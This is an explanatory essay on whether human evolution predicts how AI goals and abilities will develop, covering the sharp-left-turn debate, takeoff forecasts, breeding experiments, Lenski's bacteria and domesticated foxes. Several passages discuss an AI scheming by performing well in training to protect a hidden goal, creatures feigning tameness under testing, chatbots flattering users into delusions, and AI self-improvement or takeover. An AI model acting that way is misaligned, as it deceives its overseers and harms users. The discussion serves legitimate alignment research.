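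### Was it really the loss of learning at death?

Jan Kulveit is less confident than Pope that culture caused the jump. In *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, he compares modern humans to chihuahuas, which are far more loyal and harmless than wolves. That difference doesn't show that wolves became dogs because ancestral chihuahuas were already unusually loyal and harmless. Similarly, human children's great capacity to absorb knowledge may be a result of thousands of generations of life with culture rather than its cause. Other changes might also have been important. Fire let people spend less energy on digestion, language let them pass on information reliably, and groups became better at coordinating.

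Kulveit thinks this partly undermines Pope's conclusions about AI. How much it does depends on the other explanations. If cooked food was the decisive change, it is as irrelevant to a neural network as death is. Doubts about culture support Soares's view only if they make us take more seriously a cause that AI could share.

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, attributes the human jump to a loop in which people generate new ideas, select the good ones, and accumulate them, so that each round starts from a better position than the last. A potter might try several clays, notice which pots crack, and teach her apprentices to use the clay that holds. Living long enough to teach them lets knowledge accumulate, but she also needs to be able to come up with ideas and recognise good ones.

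Pope thinks AI developers have, in effect, already taken their sharp left turn, because they keep what their models learn. Byrnes's account suggests otherwise, since a model trained to predict human writing receives the results of thousands of years of this loop without going through it. The model could still enter the loop later and make discoveries that no human text contains. Byrnes had raised a similar objection in a comment on Pope's essay. According to Mowshowitz, Byrnes observed that the language models of 2023 could not learn autonomously, unlike humans and AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Byrnes expected later language models to gain this ability.

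Pope responded that autonomous learning mostly works where it is easier to judge an idea than to produce one. In Go, the rules determine who won. In mathematics, a program can check a formal proof, and developers already train models on many of the models' own attempts at problems with checkable answers. Nobody has a similar checker for diplomacy or for running a company. This might mean that AIs enter the loop in one field after another, which would be less sudden than Soares expects. But people entered the loop in almost every field without a formal checker, so one can't be strictly necessary.

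If Byrnes is right, his explanation also bears on alignment. Some people argue that alignment carries over to new situations better than abilities do, the opposite of what Soares claims. Byrnes thinks the two sides disagree partly because they imagine different amounts of supervision, from people reviewing an AI's every step to the AI learning for a long time by itself. He finds the comparison with humans partly reassuring and partly worrying, and ends up mostly pessimistic.

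Pope says two processes could still make AI progress fast, and Mowshowitz sees much the same loop in both. He compares AIs that improve AI research to people working out how to educate other people, and AIs that collect new data to parents who prepare lessons for their children. He adds that the periods of history have been getting shorter. Farming societies lasted for millennia before industry, industrial societies for centuries before computers, and the computer age for decades before AI, so a transition lasting a few years would continue the pattern. However, historians tend to divide the recent past more finely because they know more about it, which may account for some of this acceleration.

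They also disagree about whether alignment methods would still work after such a change. Pope lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in ability, which makes 88 pairs, and he doesn't expect a catastrophic conflict in any of them. For example, developers can train a model on human ratings whether or not they have found a more efficient way to choose its size. Mowshowitz replies that these advances all leave models at a broadly similar level of ability. Soares expects alignment techniques to work at that level, so Pope's pairs can't show that Soares is wrong about higher levels.

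### What were chimpanzees selected for?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, accepts that humans are vastly more powerful than chimpanzees but doesn't think we should expect a similar gap between one AI and the next. Issawiki's *Changing selection pressures argument* traces his argument to a 2018 blog post, which Richard Ngo quotes at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020).

Selection favoured chimpanzees for skills that helped them survive and breed, never for doing science, designing technology or accumulating culture. The skills it favoured overlap only slightly with those that made humans powerful. Simple changes might therefore have made chimpanzees much better at technology, but selection did not favour those changes. Culture also helps a whole group, while selection mostly acts on individuals, who gain little from teaching others. When conditions changed and these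 other skills became valuable, they improved very quickly.

AI developers, by contrast, are always trying to make their systems more useful. If a simple change would make an AI much more useful, they should find it early, while their systems are still weak in other respects. Christiano therefore expects usefulness to grow fairly smoothly. An AI with a chimpanzee's general ability, but built to be useful, might be much more useful to people than a chimpanzee.

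Ngo considers three explanations for why other animals lack advanced culture, and gives a rough probability that each is the most important:

| Explanation | Ngo's probability |
|---|---|
| Culture is not very useful to animals with weaker general and social skills | 40% |
| Culture would be useful to them, but selection does not directly favour it | 45% |
| Cultural skills are too complex for them to acquire | 15% |

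Christiano's argument fits the second explanation best. The first would allow a jump even if selection had favoured cultural skills all along. Ngo cites work by Lewis and Laland on how faithfully animals copy a skill. Suppose each learner copies it correctly with probability f. Then, on average, the first failure comes at learner number

1 / (1 − f)

This is the tenth learner if f is 90%, the twentieth if it is 95%, and the hundredth if it is 99%. A species that gets steadily better at imitation will gain very little culture at first and a great deal later. Similarly, if an AI gets steadily less likely to make a mistake at each step of a long task, the length of the tasks it can finish could rise sharply, even if its developers were aiming for long tasks from the start.

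Ngo also doubts that developers will quickly find every simple improvement, and he gives only a 30% chance that they will continually pursue all the simple but powerful ones available. For example, AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early type in their book *Perceptrons*. Ngo suspects that researchers who had studied chimpanzees but never seen cultural learning would not have guessed how much it could help the animals.

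One commenter on Ngo's post replies that developers don't need to be clever for Christiano to be right. Even if they searched as blindly as evolution did, they would still score their systems on usefulness, which evolution didn't do. This is a good defence of Christiano if developers can measure the kind of usefulness they want, but Ngo thinks they often can't. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 to predict text and hoped that other skills would follow. Any skill that developers get indirectly like this could appear abruptly.

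Yudkowsky made a different objection in a 2021 written debate with Christiano. He agreed that generality should develop somewhat differently if developers aim for it, but he argued that selection did not favour early humans for their usefulness either. It favoured them for abilities like chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, and much the same brain could later build nuclear power plants. Relatively few genetic changes separate us from chimpanzees, so it must be possible to add a small number of parts to a chimpanzee-like design and gain ability in many fields at once. AI developers might come across something similar.

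He also thinks a small improvement can have a huge effect once each round of a process drives the next. In a nuclear reactor, each fission releases neutrons that may cause further fissions. If every 1,000 neutrons lead to 999 in the next round, the number falls to about 1/22,000 of its starting value after 10,000 rounds. If they lead to 1,001, it grows about 22,000-fold. An AI that is slightly better at improving AIs could likewise be much more dangerous than its predecessor.

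Yudkowsky shows that a gap like the one between chimpanzees and humans could appear in AI. He gives less reason to think developers will cross it without first building weaker general systems that people find useful. In 2021 he allowed that a weak form of generality might well come first, and he described GPT-3 as general in a strangely shallow way. Since then, hundreds of millions of people have started using language models that were reliable at some things and very bad at others, which looks more like what Christiano expected.

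### An olympiad, a trend line and the world economy

Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a forecast they disagreed about that would be settled fairly soon. They chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano put the probability that an AI would perform at gold-medal level by 2025 at less than 8%, while Yudkowsky put it at more than 16%.

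In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-level results on the International Math Olympiad. OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, quoted in Simon Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (2025), said that OpenAI's model worked under the same time limits as the students, without tools or the internet. He also said that OpenAI had not reached this level with narrow methods made for the task. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* calls that claim the most impressive part of OpenAI's result.

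Yudkowsky had given the event about twice the probability that Christiano had. If this were the only evidence, someone who had trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one. Christiano had written that a gold medal might raise his probability of a very fast takeoff from 30% to 50%, or somewhat less if the AI could not solve the hardest problems. In 2025, both companies' systems solved five of the six problems and failed on the sixth, which is usually the hardest.

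Christiano had also warned that the forecast was weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in well-funded fields, because few people had invested in automated theorem proving and there was no real trend to extrapolate. It was even weaker evidence about human evolution. After the result came in, one commenter admitted losing track of which views about AI had led the two men to disagree.

The research organisation METR measures how long software and research tasks take a skilled person, and finds the length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR reported that this length had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. Those rates amount to 3.6-fold and 17-fold growth per year. METR later lowered its figures for some recent models by up to 20%, and in May 2026 it warned that its test set could not reliably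 measure success on tasks longer than 16 hours.

Progress has therefore become faster, but mostly through a long series of models that each improved on the last. This is roughly what Christiano and Pope would expect. It is only weak evidence against Soares, because he doesn't predict erratic progress before the turn. The brains of human ancestors also grew for millions of years before humans could land on the Moon. If someone thinks a record like this was 90% likely on Christiano's view and 60% likely on Soares's, it should shift their odds by a factor of 1.5 towards Christiano.

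Whether progress looks sudden also depends on the measure. *What role should evolutionary analogies play in understanding AI takeoff speeds?* warns that it is hard to know which trend to watch, or to tell a real break in a trend from noise. An AI whose olympiad score rises steadily can seem to jump in ability in the year it passes the gold-medal cut-off.

Soares has said that a technical understanding of intelligence might change his mind, and so might an AI that passed certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn. He doesn't name the thresholds but hopes to recognise them when he sees them. He did say in advance that good answers to moral questions would not count. He argues that chimpanzees follow human cues better than squirrels do, but that this doesn't make an enhanced chimpanzee any more likely to give up its hunger for the sake of genetic fitness. It was fair of him to rule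 these answers out beforehand, but because he named no thresholds, nobody can use the progress of 2025 and 2026 to show that he was wrong.

Christiano proposed a much clearer test. He predicted that the world economy would double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. Yudkowsky expects no such period, because he thinks regulation and slow adoption will keep the economy near its usual growth rate until an AI is powerful enough to ignore them. World output grew by about 3% in 2025, and forecasters expected similar growth for 2026, which is consistent with both predictions.

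## What would have to be varied to learn why the human case turned out as it did?

To learn why human evolution turned out as it did, we would have to compare it with other cases, as Mill's method requires, and we have no others. Growth figures may eventually settle whether Yudkowsky or Christiano was right about AI, but they won't explain the human case.

Natural selection had no foresight, acted on genomes, and never corrected a person's desires after birth. These conditions all held in the only case we can observe, so any of them might explain why people ended up wanting things other than fitness.

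### Seven differences, 128 combinations

Natural selection and AI training differ in at least seven features that could affect which goals a system ends up with.

| Feature | Natural selection and humans | Developers and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight of the designer | None | Developers can predict some effects of a change |
| Information per update | At most a few bits per birth | A slope for every weight |
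| Whether the system can represent the objective | Nobody had a concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the twentieth century | A language model can describe what its developers want |
| What the process adjusts | Genomes, which then build brains | The working network itself |
| Supervision during life | None | Developers can watch, correct and retrain |
| Speed of environmental change | Much faster than selection could adjust people's drives | Developers can retrain within months, but users can create new situations within minutes |
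| Direct access to internals | None | Developers can read and edit every weight, though they understand few of them |

If half of a litter of pups survives, natural selection provides at most one bit of information per pup, the answer to a single yes-or-no question, and that doesn't show which of their genes mattered. A step of gradient descent provides a separate slope for each of billions of weights. Many of those slopes are noisy or redundant, so a bit-for-bit comparison would be misleading, but the gap is still enormous.

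As for representing the objective, *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* points out that a dog's genome contains no concept of what people want from a companion. Gradient descent is much better at putting such concepts into a network. A model that has the concept may still not pursue what people want, just as many biologists understand genetic fitness but don't pursue it.

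If each of the seven features can take two values, there are 2^7, or 128, possible combinations, and human evolution happened under one of them. Two values are too few, though. *The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, borrows a framework from Peter Godfrey-Smith in which processes are more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. Three values per feature would make 2,187 combinations. Boudry and Friederich regard direction by intelligent agents as the most important difference between evolution and AI development, but they mention others that the table leaves out. For example, AI developers copy ideas freely from one another's systems, whereas animals inherit nearly everything from their parents. Each additional two-valued feature doubles the number of combinations.

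If the features' effects simply add up, eight well-chosen settings are enough to estimate all seven. But the features probably interact. Foresight is of little use to a designer who can't change anything, and access to a system's internals helps someone who is supervising it more than someone who no longer is. Seven features form 21 pairs, so estimating an effect for each pair as well as each feature takes at least 29 settings (one for the baseline, 7 for the features and 21 for the pairs).

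Luck is a further problem, because even two histories with all the same settings might end differently. Let p be the chance that a rerun of human evolution produces a different outcome. If n reruns all end the same way, we can find the largest p that remains plausible by asking which value would make such a perfect record only 5% likely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

After one run, p, the chance of a different result, could be as high as 95%. After 30 identical results it could still be 9.5%, and lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300. Thirty runs at each of 128 settings would make 3,840 histories. If each lasted 6 million years, the time since our line separated from the chimpanzees', running them one after another would take 23 billion years, longer than the universe has existed.

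Human history contains a few small comparisons that can teach us something about the effect of a new technology, because the technology varied across times and places while the drives stayed roughly the same. For instance, births in France began to fall in the late eighteenth century, long before the pill arrived in the 1960s, which suggests that the pill is not the main reason people have small families. But no human population had a designer who could see ahead or a supervisor who adjusted its neurons, so comparing populations can't show what either would have changed.

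### Humans bred for friendliness

Nobody can run these histories, so people imagine them instead. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano calls natural selection a relatively weak analogy for AI training, mainly because developers can deliberately shape the result, and he prefers the analogy of animal breeding. He imagines people breeding humans for friendliness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). He thinks the humans they bred would quite likely have both traits, at least within the range of behaviour that humans show today. If the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the process carefully, he thinks it might fail only at a level far beyond present human abilities.

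The thought experiment adds foresight and lets the breeders keep pace with the creatures they select, but genomes are still their only tool and they still have very little information per generation. If breeding works despite these limits, gradient descent has a good chance of working better.

The arithmetic of breeding is on Christiano's side. Breeders use a simple rule:

gain per generation = heritability × (average of the chosen parents − average of the population)

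Suppose friendliness has a heritability of 0.4 and follows a bell curve, and the breeders choose the friendliest 10% as parents. Those parents average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so the next generation's average rises by 0.7 standard deviations. If heritability and variation stay the same, after five generations, or little more than a century, the average person would be 3.5 standard deviations friendlier, a level that only about one person in 4,300 reaches today.

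However, breeders can only select the friendliness they can measure. If the genes that make people score well on the breeders' test overlap only partly with the genes that make them friendly, real friendliness rises more slowly than it would if breeders could select for it directly. With a genetic correlation of 0.5 and equal heritability, it rises half as fast. Some of the people being bred would also work out that those who seem friendly get to have children. A person who wanted children and disliked the breeders would have a reason to be charming, so breeding might favour a talent for charm along with friendliness.

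Christiano trusts the intuition that breeding for docility would work on clever creatures much as it works on docile ones, because the breeders are nearly as clever and can set traps for creatures that only pretend to be docile. He has also argued that docility is an easier target than devotion to one precise and complicated goal. The thought experiment is much less comforting to people who expect an AI to quickly become far cleverer than its overseers. Christiano and these people disagree about how large that gap will be, and human evolution offers no direct evidence about it because nobody was overseeing our ancestors.

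### A million years of stacking bricks

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers what would happen if natural selection kept acting strongly on humans after they understood fitness, with no limit on time. In reality, people learned the concept about a century ago, and selection has had only a few generations to act since then.

There are several possible outcomes. People might come to want genetic descendants for their own sake. They might keep the kinds of desires they have now, while selection changed the strength of those desires until they led to many children again (a stronger longing for babies, say, and less interest in careers). Or they might still want something else entirely, and have many children only because a large family helped them get it. All three kinds of people could have the same number of children, so counting children wouldn't distinguish them.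 Carlsmith has no clear conviction about which outcome would occur.

He also notes that selection adjusts genomes, whereas AI training adjusts something more like a brain, and he addresses this difference with another example. A trillionaire offers a deal to a long-lived altruist who has no interest in bricks. The altruist must stack bricks in a desert for a million years while a machine continually alters all of his neurons, making whatever he just did more likely when he stacks better than expected and less likely when he stacks worse. At the end he gets many billions of dollars, which he can spend on good causes if he still wants to.

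Some people who worry about AI would expect a mind to keep its values if it already pursues a high training score as a means to its own ends. On this view, which Carlsmith calls the crystallization hypothesis, such a mind has nothing to gain from new ends, so training improves its skills but doesn't change its goals. An AI could therefore protect an unwanted goal by doing well in training.

Carlsmith doubts it. He thinks the altruist would probably learn to love the finer points of brick-stacking and feel disgust at a badly stacked brick. His second example is an animal-rights activist who is attached to the same kind of machine and works for decades on a factory farm to donate the wages. He suspects the activist would at least become much less tender towards the animals nearby. Both examples rely on the intuition that goals and skills are tangled together in a mind, so a process that changes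 one will usually change the other.

This outcome would be bad for the altruist but fairly good for the trillionaire, if he really wanted someone devoted to bricks. A developer is in the trillionaire's position. If Carlsmith's intuition is right, continued training would tend to erode a hidden goal, though the AI might come to love something that merely correlated with the score. Carlsmith also relays a complication from Katja Grace, which is that an AI behaving well only to gain power later would get the same score whether it planned to use that power for paperclips or for staples. Its goal might therefore drift from one to the other during training, and an AI that foresaw this would have less reason to behave well for the sake of its paperclips.

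Most of this comes from intuition about what people are like, but Carlsmith does use the human case as evidence once. Some theories predict that training produces whatever goal is simplest for the system to have, even one unrelated to the training, so a system trained to collect gold coins might end up with the goal of maximising hydrogen. Carlsmith says human goals aren't like this, since their relation to reproduction is very easy to understand. He adds that evolution may depend heavily on the path it happens to take, so the comparison may be a poor guide to a training process that doesn't.

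### A designer who leaves

Byrnes imagines natural selection as a designer, Ev, who has foresight but few other added abilities. Ev writes people's innate drives but does not supervise the people afterwards, roughly as a programmer might write the reward for an AI and then let it learn by itself for a long time.

If Ev wants people to have many descendants and foresees contraception, Ev can add a stronger desire for babies to the desire for sex. Ev could also leave out some drives that cause trouble. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* observes that human brains often reward people for cruelty, cheating and lying, and that people can't choose what their own brains reward, whereas AI developers can choose what their systems are rewarded for.

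But a drive has to respond to something a brain can detect. A newborn's round face and large eyes are easy to detect, but puppies and dolls have them too. People given a desire for babies might fill their houses with puppies, and Ev would no longer be there to correct the problem. Ev would have to foresee this and every later invention that satisfies the drive without producing descendants. Byrnes ends up mostly pessimistic. How far one agrees depends on how likely one thinks a clever designer is to miss something important.

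In *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens whose drives would be closer to what Ev wants. These aliens became good at mathematics before they started living in large groups. Selection might have given them an instinct for how much heredity they share with each individual, such as 50% with one and 12.5% with another. They might then form alliances based on shared genes and never develop a feeling of kinship that could extend to anyone. They could represent something close to fitness from early on. The example changes only the order in which mathematical ability and life in large groups evolved, and that order isn't one of the seven features.

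Unlike Ev, most developers don't leave. A forum comment, *One very crucial advantage we have over evolution is that our goals*, says that during a human life, nobody corrected misplaced rewards or gathered new experiences to fix a problem in the person's behaviour. The comment compares evolution to the whole field of machine-learning research, and one person's learning to a training run. In this comparison, Ev is an AI researcher who never looks at the results. Even researchers who do look can reward the wrong thing. For example, some chatbots have encouraged users' delusions because their training also rewarded them for being pleasant to talk to.

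### Twelve flasks

The imagined histories all depend on intuitions about minds that nobody has seen. Biologists can rerun real histories, at least for creatures that breed quickly and survive freezing. Stephen Jay Gould made the idea famous with his image of replaying the tape of life, which he expected to produce a radically different result. Simon Conway Morris disagrees. In *Evolution: like any other science it is predictable* (2010), he points to many features that evolved more than once. For example, bacteria and archaea independently evolved the rotating motors that drive their whip-like tails.

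Biologists call this "contingency", which can mean two things, as *Phenotypic and Genotypic Adaptation of Escherichia coli to Thermal Stress* (2023) explains. Luck can lead the same starting point to different outcomes, or the outcome can depend on history, meaning where the population started. Biologists measure the effect of luck by evolving many populations from one ancestor, and the effect of history by evolving populations from different ancestors in the same surroundings.

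The microbiologist Richard Lenski began the best-known experiment of this kind in 1988. He founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from nearly identical cells and kept them in flasks of broth containing a little glucose. Every day his team moved a hundredth of each population to a fresh flask, and every few months they froze a sample. The broth also contained plenty of citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use as food when oxygen is present. After about 15 years and 31,500 generations, one population evolved the ability to do so. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) note in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* that it was still the only one of the twelve with this ability after 30 years.

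In *Historical Contingency and the Evolution of a Key Innovation* (2008), Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski tested whether that population had been lucky or had a special history. They thawed ancestors from many points in its past and let them evolve again. If the ability needed only one rare mutation, early and late ancestors should have been equally likely to evolve it.

| Round | Populations restarted | Populations that evolved citrate use |
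|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 4 |
| 2 | 340 | 5 |
| 3 | 2,800 | 8 |
| Total | 3,212 | 17 |

All 17 came from ancestors frozen at generation 20,000 or later. So by then, long before citrate use appeared, the population had apparently acquired something that made it easier to evolve. Luck also mattered, because nearly all the restarted populations failed, including most of those with late ancestors. Leon and colleagues link the delay to competition, arguing that the population had to keep its potential to evolve citrate use until competition eased.

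Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich (2016) then changed the conditions by giving *E. coli* citrate with little or nothing else to eat, so cells that could use it had an immediate advantage. They obtained 46 independent citrate-using mutants, some in as few as 12 generations. They concluded that the ability had been rare in Lenski's flasks because of how he ran the experiment. In *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (2025), Minnich and Hovde still dispute that the single success in twelve flasks shows how much evolution depends on its history.

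Both results can be right, because a population's history made a large difference when selection for citrate use was weak and much less when selection was strong. An experiment that varied only history or only selection would miss an effect like this. This is a good reason not to assume that the seven features of the human case act separately.

When experimenters arranged the flask to reward one particular ability, the cells evolved it very quickly. Christiano would expect AI developers who aim for a useful machine to succeed quickly too. The experimenters could easily check for the ability by seeing whether the cells grew. It is harder to tell whether people could produce a particular goal as quickly, because many goals can lead to the same behaviour during the test.

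Turner, Blount and Lenski (2015), in *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype*, describe a case that should caution anyone who reasons from one history. After some bacteria in a flask evolved the ability to eat citrate, others went on living on glucose and on the citrate-eaters' leftovers. The two kinds lived together for more than 10,000 generations before the glucose-eaters died out. To test the obvious explanation, that the citrate-eaters had finally become good enough to drive them out, Turner and colleagues restarted the population from two frozen samples taken before the extinction, with 20 copies of each, and ran them for 500 generations. The glucose-eaters survived in all 40 copies, so the researchers inferred that a rare laboratory accident had killed them off in the original flask.

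By the formula for identical reruns, 40 survivals in a row mean the chance of extinction was at most about 7%. Without frozen samples, a biologist would probably have settled on a plausible but wrong explanation based on competition. We have several plausible explanations for the human case, but no frozen samples to test them with.

Whether evolution repeats itself can also depend on whether we compare genes or traits. *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution* (2013) found that history affected the genes of evolving viruses but not their traits. Human evolution might be similar. If we reran it, different genes might produce clever creatures, and those creatures might or might not still want sweet food and friends instead of fitness.

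None of these experiments could have produced general intelligence. Lenski's populations have passed through more than 75,000 generations, about a third as many as our lineage has had since it split from the chimpanzees'. But bacteria are single cells with no nervous system. Selection in a flask of sugar water favors fast growth, and the flask contains no problems that intelligence would help solve.

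### Friendly foxes

The nearest real counterpart to Christiano's thought experiment began in Siberia in 1959. The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev and his colleague Lyudmila Trut took silver foxes from fur farms and bred them for tameness. They tested how the young foxes reacted to a person who offered food and tried to touch them. They typically let no more than 5% of the males and about 20% of the females breed. They didn't train the foxes and kept their contact with people brief, so that any change would be genetic.

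The friendliest foxes whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters like dogs. In *Early Canid Domestication* (1999), Trut reported that 18% of the pups were in this group by the tenth generation and 35% by the twentieth. The team also bred a separate line for aggression, and those foxes became more hostile to people. So the foxes' behavior changed in whichever direction the breeders selected, within a few decades.

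The experiment became famous for a different claim, that selection for tameness alone produces the whole set of traits common in domestic animals. Biologists inferred this because some foxes developed floppy ears, curly tails and white patches as the population grew tamer. Kathryn Lord, Elinor Karlsson and colleagues (2020) disputed the claim in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*. The foxes descended from animals bred on Canadian fur farms since the late nineteenth century, and photographs and records from those farms show that some foxes were already friendly and had white patches. Belyaev therefore started with partly domesticated animals, so the experiment can't show that his selection caused the patches.

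The critics accept that selection made the foxes tamer. But their criticism affects how quickly we should expect breeding to tame wild animals. Breeders who start with friendly animals can make progress by making existing genes more common, without waiting for new ones.

Dogs have a longer but less controlled breeding history. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* describes them as somewhat reassuring. Compared with wolves, they have smaller adrenal glands, lower levels of stress hormones and a strong hormonal response to human faces, and many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked. But the paper also acknowledges that a dog with superhuman intelligence might not want what people want, and might, for example, decide that humans are mediocre owners and build better ones.

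Boudry and Friederich use domestication to answer a different worry, from the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks. He argues that competition between AI developers is a form of natural selection and will favour selfish, power-hungry AIs. They reply that fierce competition can favour docility when people select for it, as with farm animals. But they agree with him that if AIs "go feral", copying themselves and competing without human control, the process would become much more like natural selection and could be very dangerous.

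To be informative about advanced AI, Christiano's experiment would need animals that could work out that a person was testing them, act tame until they became parents, and then behave differently. Foxes and dogs can't do this, so a breeder can trust the test. Breeding foxes for intelligence as well as tameness might eventually produce this ability, but a fox generation takes about a year, and nobody knows how many generations it would take. The fox experiment shows that breeders can change how an animal treats people, but not whether this would still work on animals that understood the breeders.

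### The experiment that would answer the question

An adequate experiment would start with many separate worlds, each containing simple creatures that can learn. The creatures in each world would be scored on one measure, and the seven features would vary between worlds according to a plan made in advance. A designer with foresight would choose the creatures' drives in some worlds, and blind variation would produce them in others. Some worlds would have supervisors who corrected creatures during their lives. Each world would run until its creatures were generally intelligent, and then long enough that they could invent ways to satisfy their drives without raising their scores, as humans did with contraception and chocolate.

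The experimenters would also have to decide beforehand what counts as wanting the measure. They could use offers like Soares's, in which a creature gives up something it enjoys for a higher score. A creature that wanted the score itself would accept even when nobody was watching and the offer was completely new to it. The experimenters would also record abilities over time to see which settings produced a sudden jump.

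With eight settings and 30 worlds at each, the plan needs 240 worlds. Each feature would be set one way in 120 worlds and the other way in the other 120, which is enough to measure, to within about 13 percentage points, its average effect on how often the creatures want something else. More settings would be safer, since the results from bacteria suggest that features interact. Either version is hopelessly impractical, because even 240 histories would take 240 times the computation Cotra estimates for evolution.

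Rerunning human evolution under different conditions would at least settle some arguments. If Pope's explanation of the human jump in capability in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* is correct, jumps should appear in worlds where selection acts on genomes, and far less often in worlds where it adjusts minds directly, whereas Soares should expect jumps in both.

Researchers could run a small version of this on AI systems today, because they can vary all seven features in a neural network:

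- For foresight, they can compare a reward that people design after thinking about how it might fail with one that a blind search produces.
- For information per update, they can train one network by gradient descent and another by making random changes to the weights and keeping those that raise the score.
- For representing the objective, they can remove every text that describes the objective from a model's training data, and compare it with a model that has read them.
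- For genomes and minds, they can search over starting networks and built-in rewards, with each network then learning from nothing, or they can train one network directly.
- For supervision, they can stop correcting some systems halfway through and let them continue to learn.
- For the speed of change, they can introduce new situations gradually or all at once.
- For access to internals, they can let some trainers examine and edit the network while others see only its behaviour.

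Researchers could repeat each run hundreds of times with different random starting weights, which is the closest anyone can come to rerunning evolution. Experiments on AI goals have already varied some of the features on this list, but seldom several at once.

The small version has two weaknesses that more repetition won't remove. The first is that it tests weak systems, while Yudkowsky and Soares are talking about what happens when a system becomes capable enough to understand its situation and change it, so the results may not carry over. Researchers can reduce this problem by repeating the experiment with networks of several sizes. It would be somewhat reassuring if supervision during life kept goals on target in small networks and worked as well in networks a thousand times larger, but worrying if it helped less and less as the networks grew.

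The other concerns independence. The most capable AI systems learn from text that people wrote, which is full of human desires. If such a system likes praise or fears being switched off, it may have learned this from the text rather than developed it through training on some other measure. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a system in a simulated world or a game, without any human text, but such systems have so far been much less general than those that learned from people.

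## Can other optimizers enlarge the sample?

Nobody will run 240 worlds, but people can observe other optimizers besides evolution. Brains learn from reward, programmers breed software, engineers train small networks to play games, and markets reward profitable firms and ruin others. Many critics of the argument from human evolution want to count such processes as further cases. A larger sample might show how often an optimizer produces something that pursues the measure it was optimized for.

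Yudkowsky objects that these are not observed cases of an outer optimizer producing an inner general intelligence. This is a strong objection to using them as evidence that goals go wrong when a system becomes generally capable, since that claim needs cases in which something became generally capable. But Yudkowsky's own reason for expecting wrong goals is that training doesn't correct a goal that still scores well, and the objection is weak here because this doesn't depend on general intelligence. If it is true, it should hold for a network that can only play one video game, so experimenters can test it on such a network.

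### Engelbart and the two takeovers

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects blog posts from late 2008 in which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to secretly use its tools to improve one another until it can more or less take over the world. He wrote that such bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in history had made a large and lasting difference to the growth of the world economy.

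Hanson then described the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who had come close to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson thought useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, which no small team can supply. He asked why anyone who doubted UberTool should believe the same story about a small team of AIs.

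Yudkowsky answered by choosing different cases. He asked how Engelbart differed from the two earlier successful world takeovers, and said he didn't mean farming or industry. He had in mind the first self-copying molecules and the human brain. He attributed the difference to a stronger feedback loop in brains, where each gain quickly helped produce the next.

Hanson preferred to call his method abstraction rather than analogy. An abstraction leaves out some details of a case, and he wanted to use abstractions that had already proved useful, such as those economists use to study innovation and growth. Yudkowsky replied that we can't learn from a few past events which details are safe to leave out. Norton would probably add that the choice of word doesn't matter, because the inference depends on facts about growth or brains that make the missing details irrelevant.

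Hanson's work on economic growth illustrates the difficulty. In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), he estimated that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people hunted, every 900 years when they farmed, and every 15 years once they had industry. Growth sped up by a factor of about 280 in the first transition and 60 in the second. Another speedup in that range would cut the doubling time from 15 years to between 20 and 91 days. This forecast relies on only two transitions, both in the same species, and the second depended on the first.

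However, Hanson's class includes a failure, which the human case lacks. Engelbart's team had a plan for self-improvement, talented people and years of work, but no takeover followed. Even one failure helps to separate the features that produce a takeover from those that merely accompany it.

### A lifetime as a training run

Steven Byrnes offers another way to enlarge the sample. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), he matches the parts of human development with the parts of a machine-learning project:

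| Humans | Machine learning |
|---|---|
| Genome | Program code, including the rule for giving rewards |
| Learning within one lifetime | One training run |
| An adult's habits of thought and action | The trained system |
| Evolution | Researchers writing the code, perhaps with an automatic search over some settings |

This mapping separates two gaps that the story about contraception combines. The first, between fitness and the rewards a brain gives itself, resembles a badly written reward rule. The second, between those rewards and what a person comes to want, resembles an unexpected result of training. Evolution provides one human example of the first gap, but every person's life is an example of the second.

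Developers sometimes run an outer search, for instance by trying many step sizes and keeping the one that trains the best network. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes expects more of this but doesn't count it in favour of the comparison with evolution, because people still design most of the inner learning program and can read it. The comparison would fit much better if developers left a blind search to invent the learning program.

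Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, and Quintin Pope argued in 2022 that human lives are a huge and neglected source of evidence about how values form. Some people care about dogs, or about strangers they will never meet. Some process in the brain must produce this care, and researchers can look for it. They can apply its principles without copying it exactly, just as cargo planes use the same aerodynamics as birds to carry loads no bird could lift.

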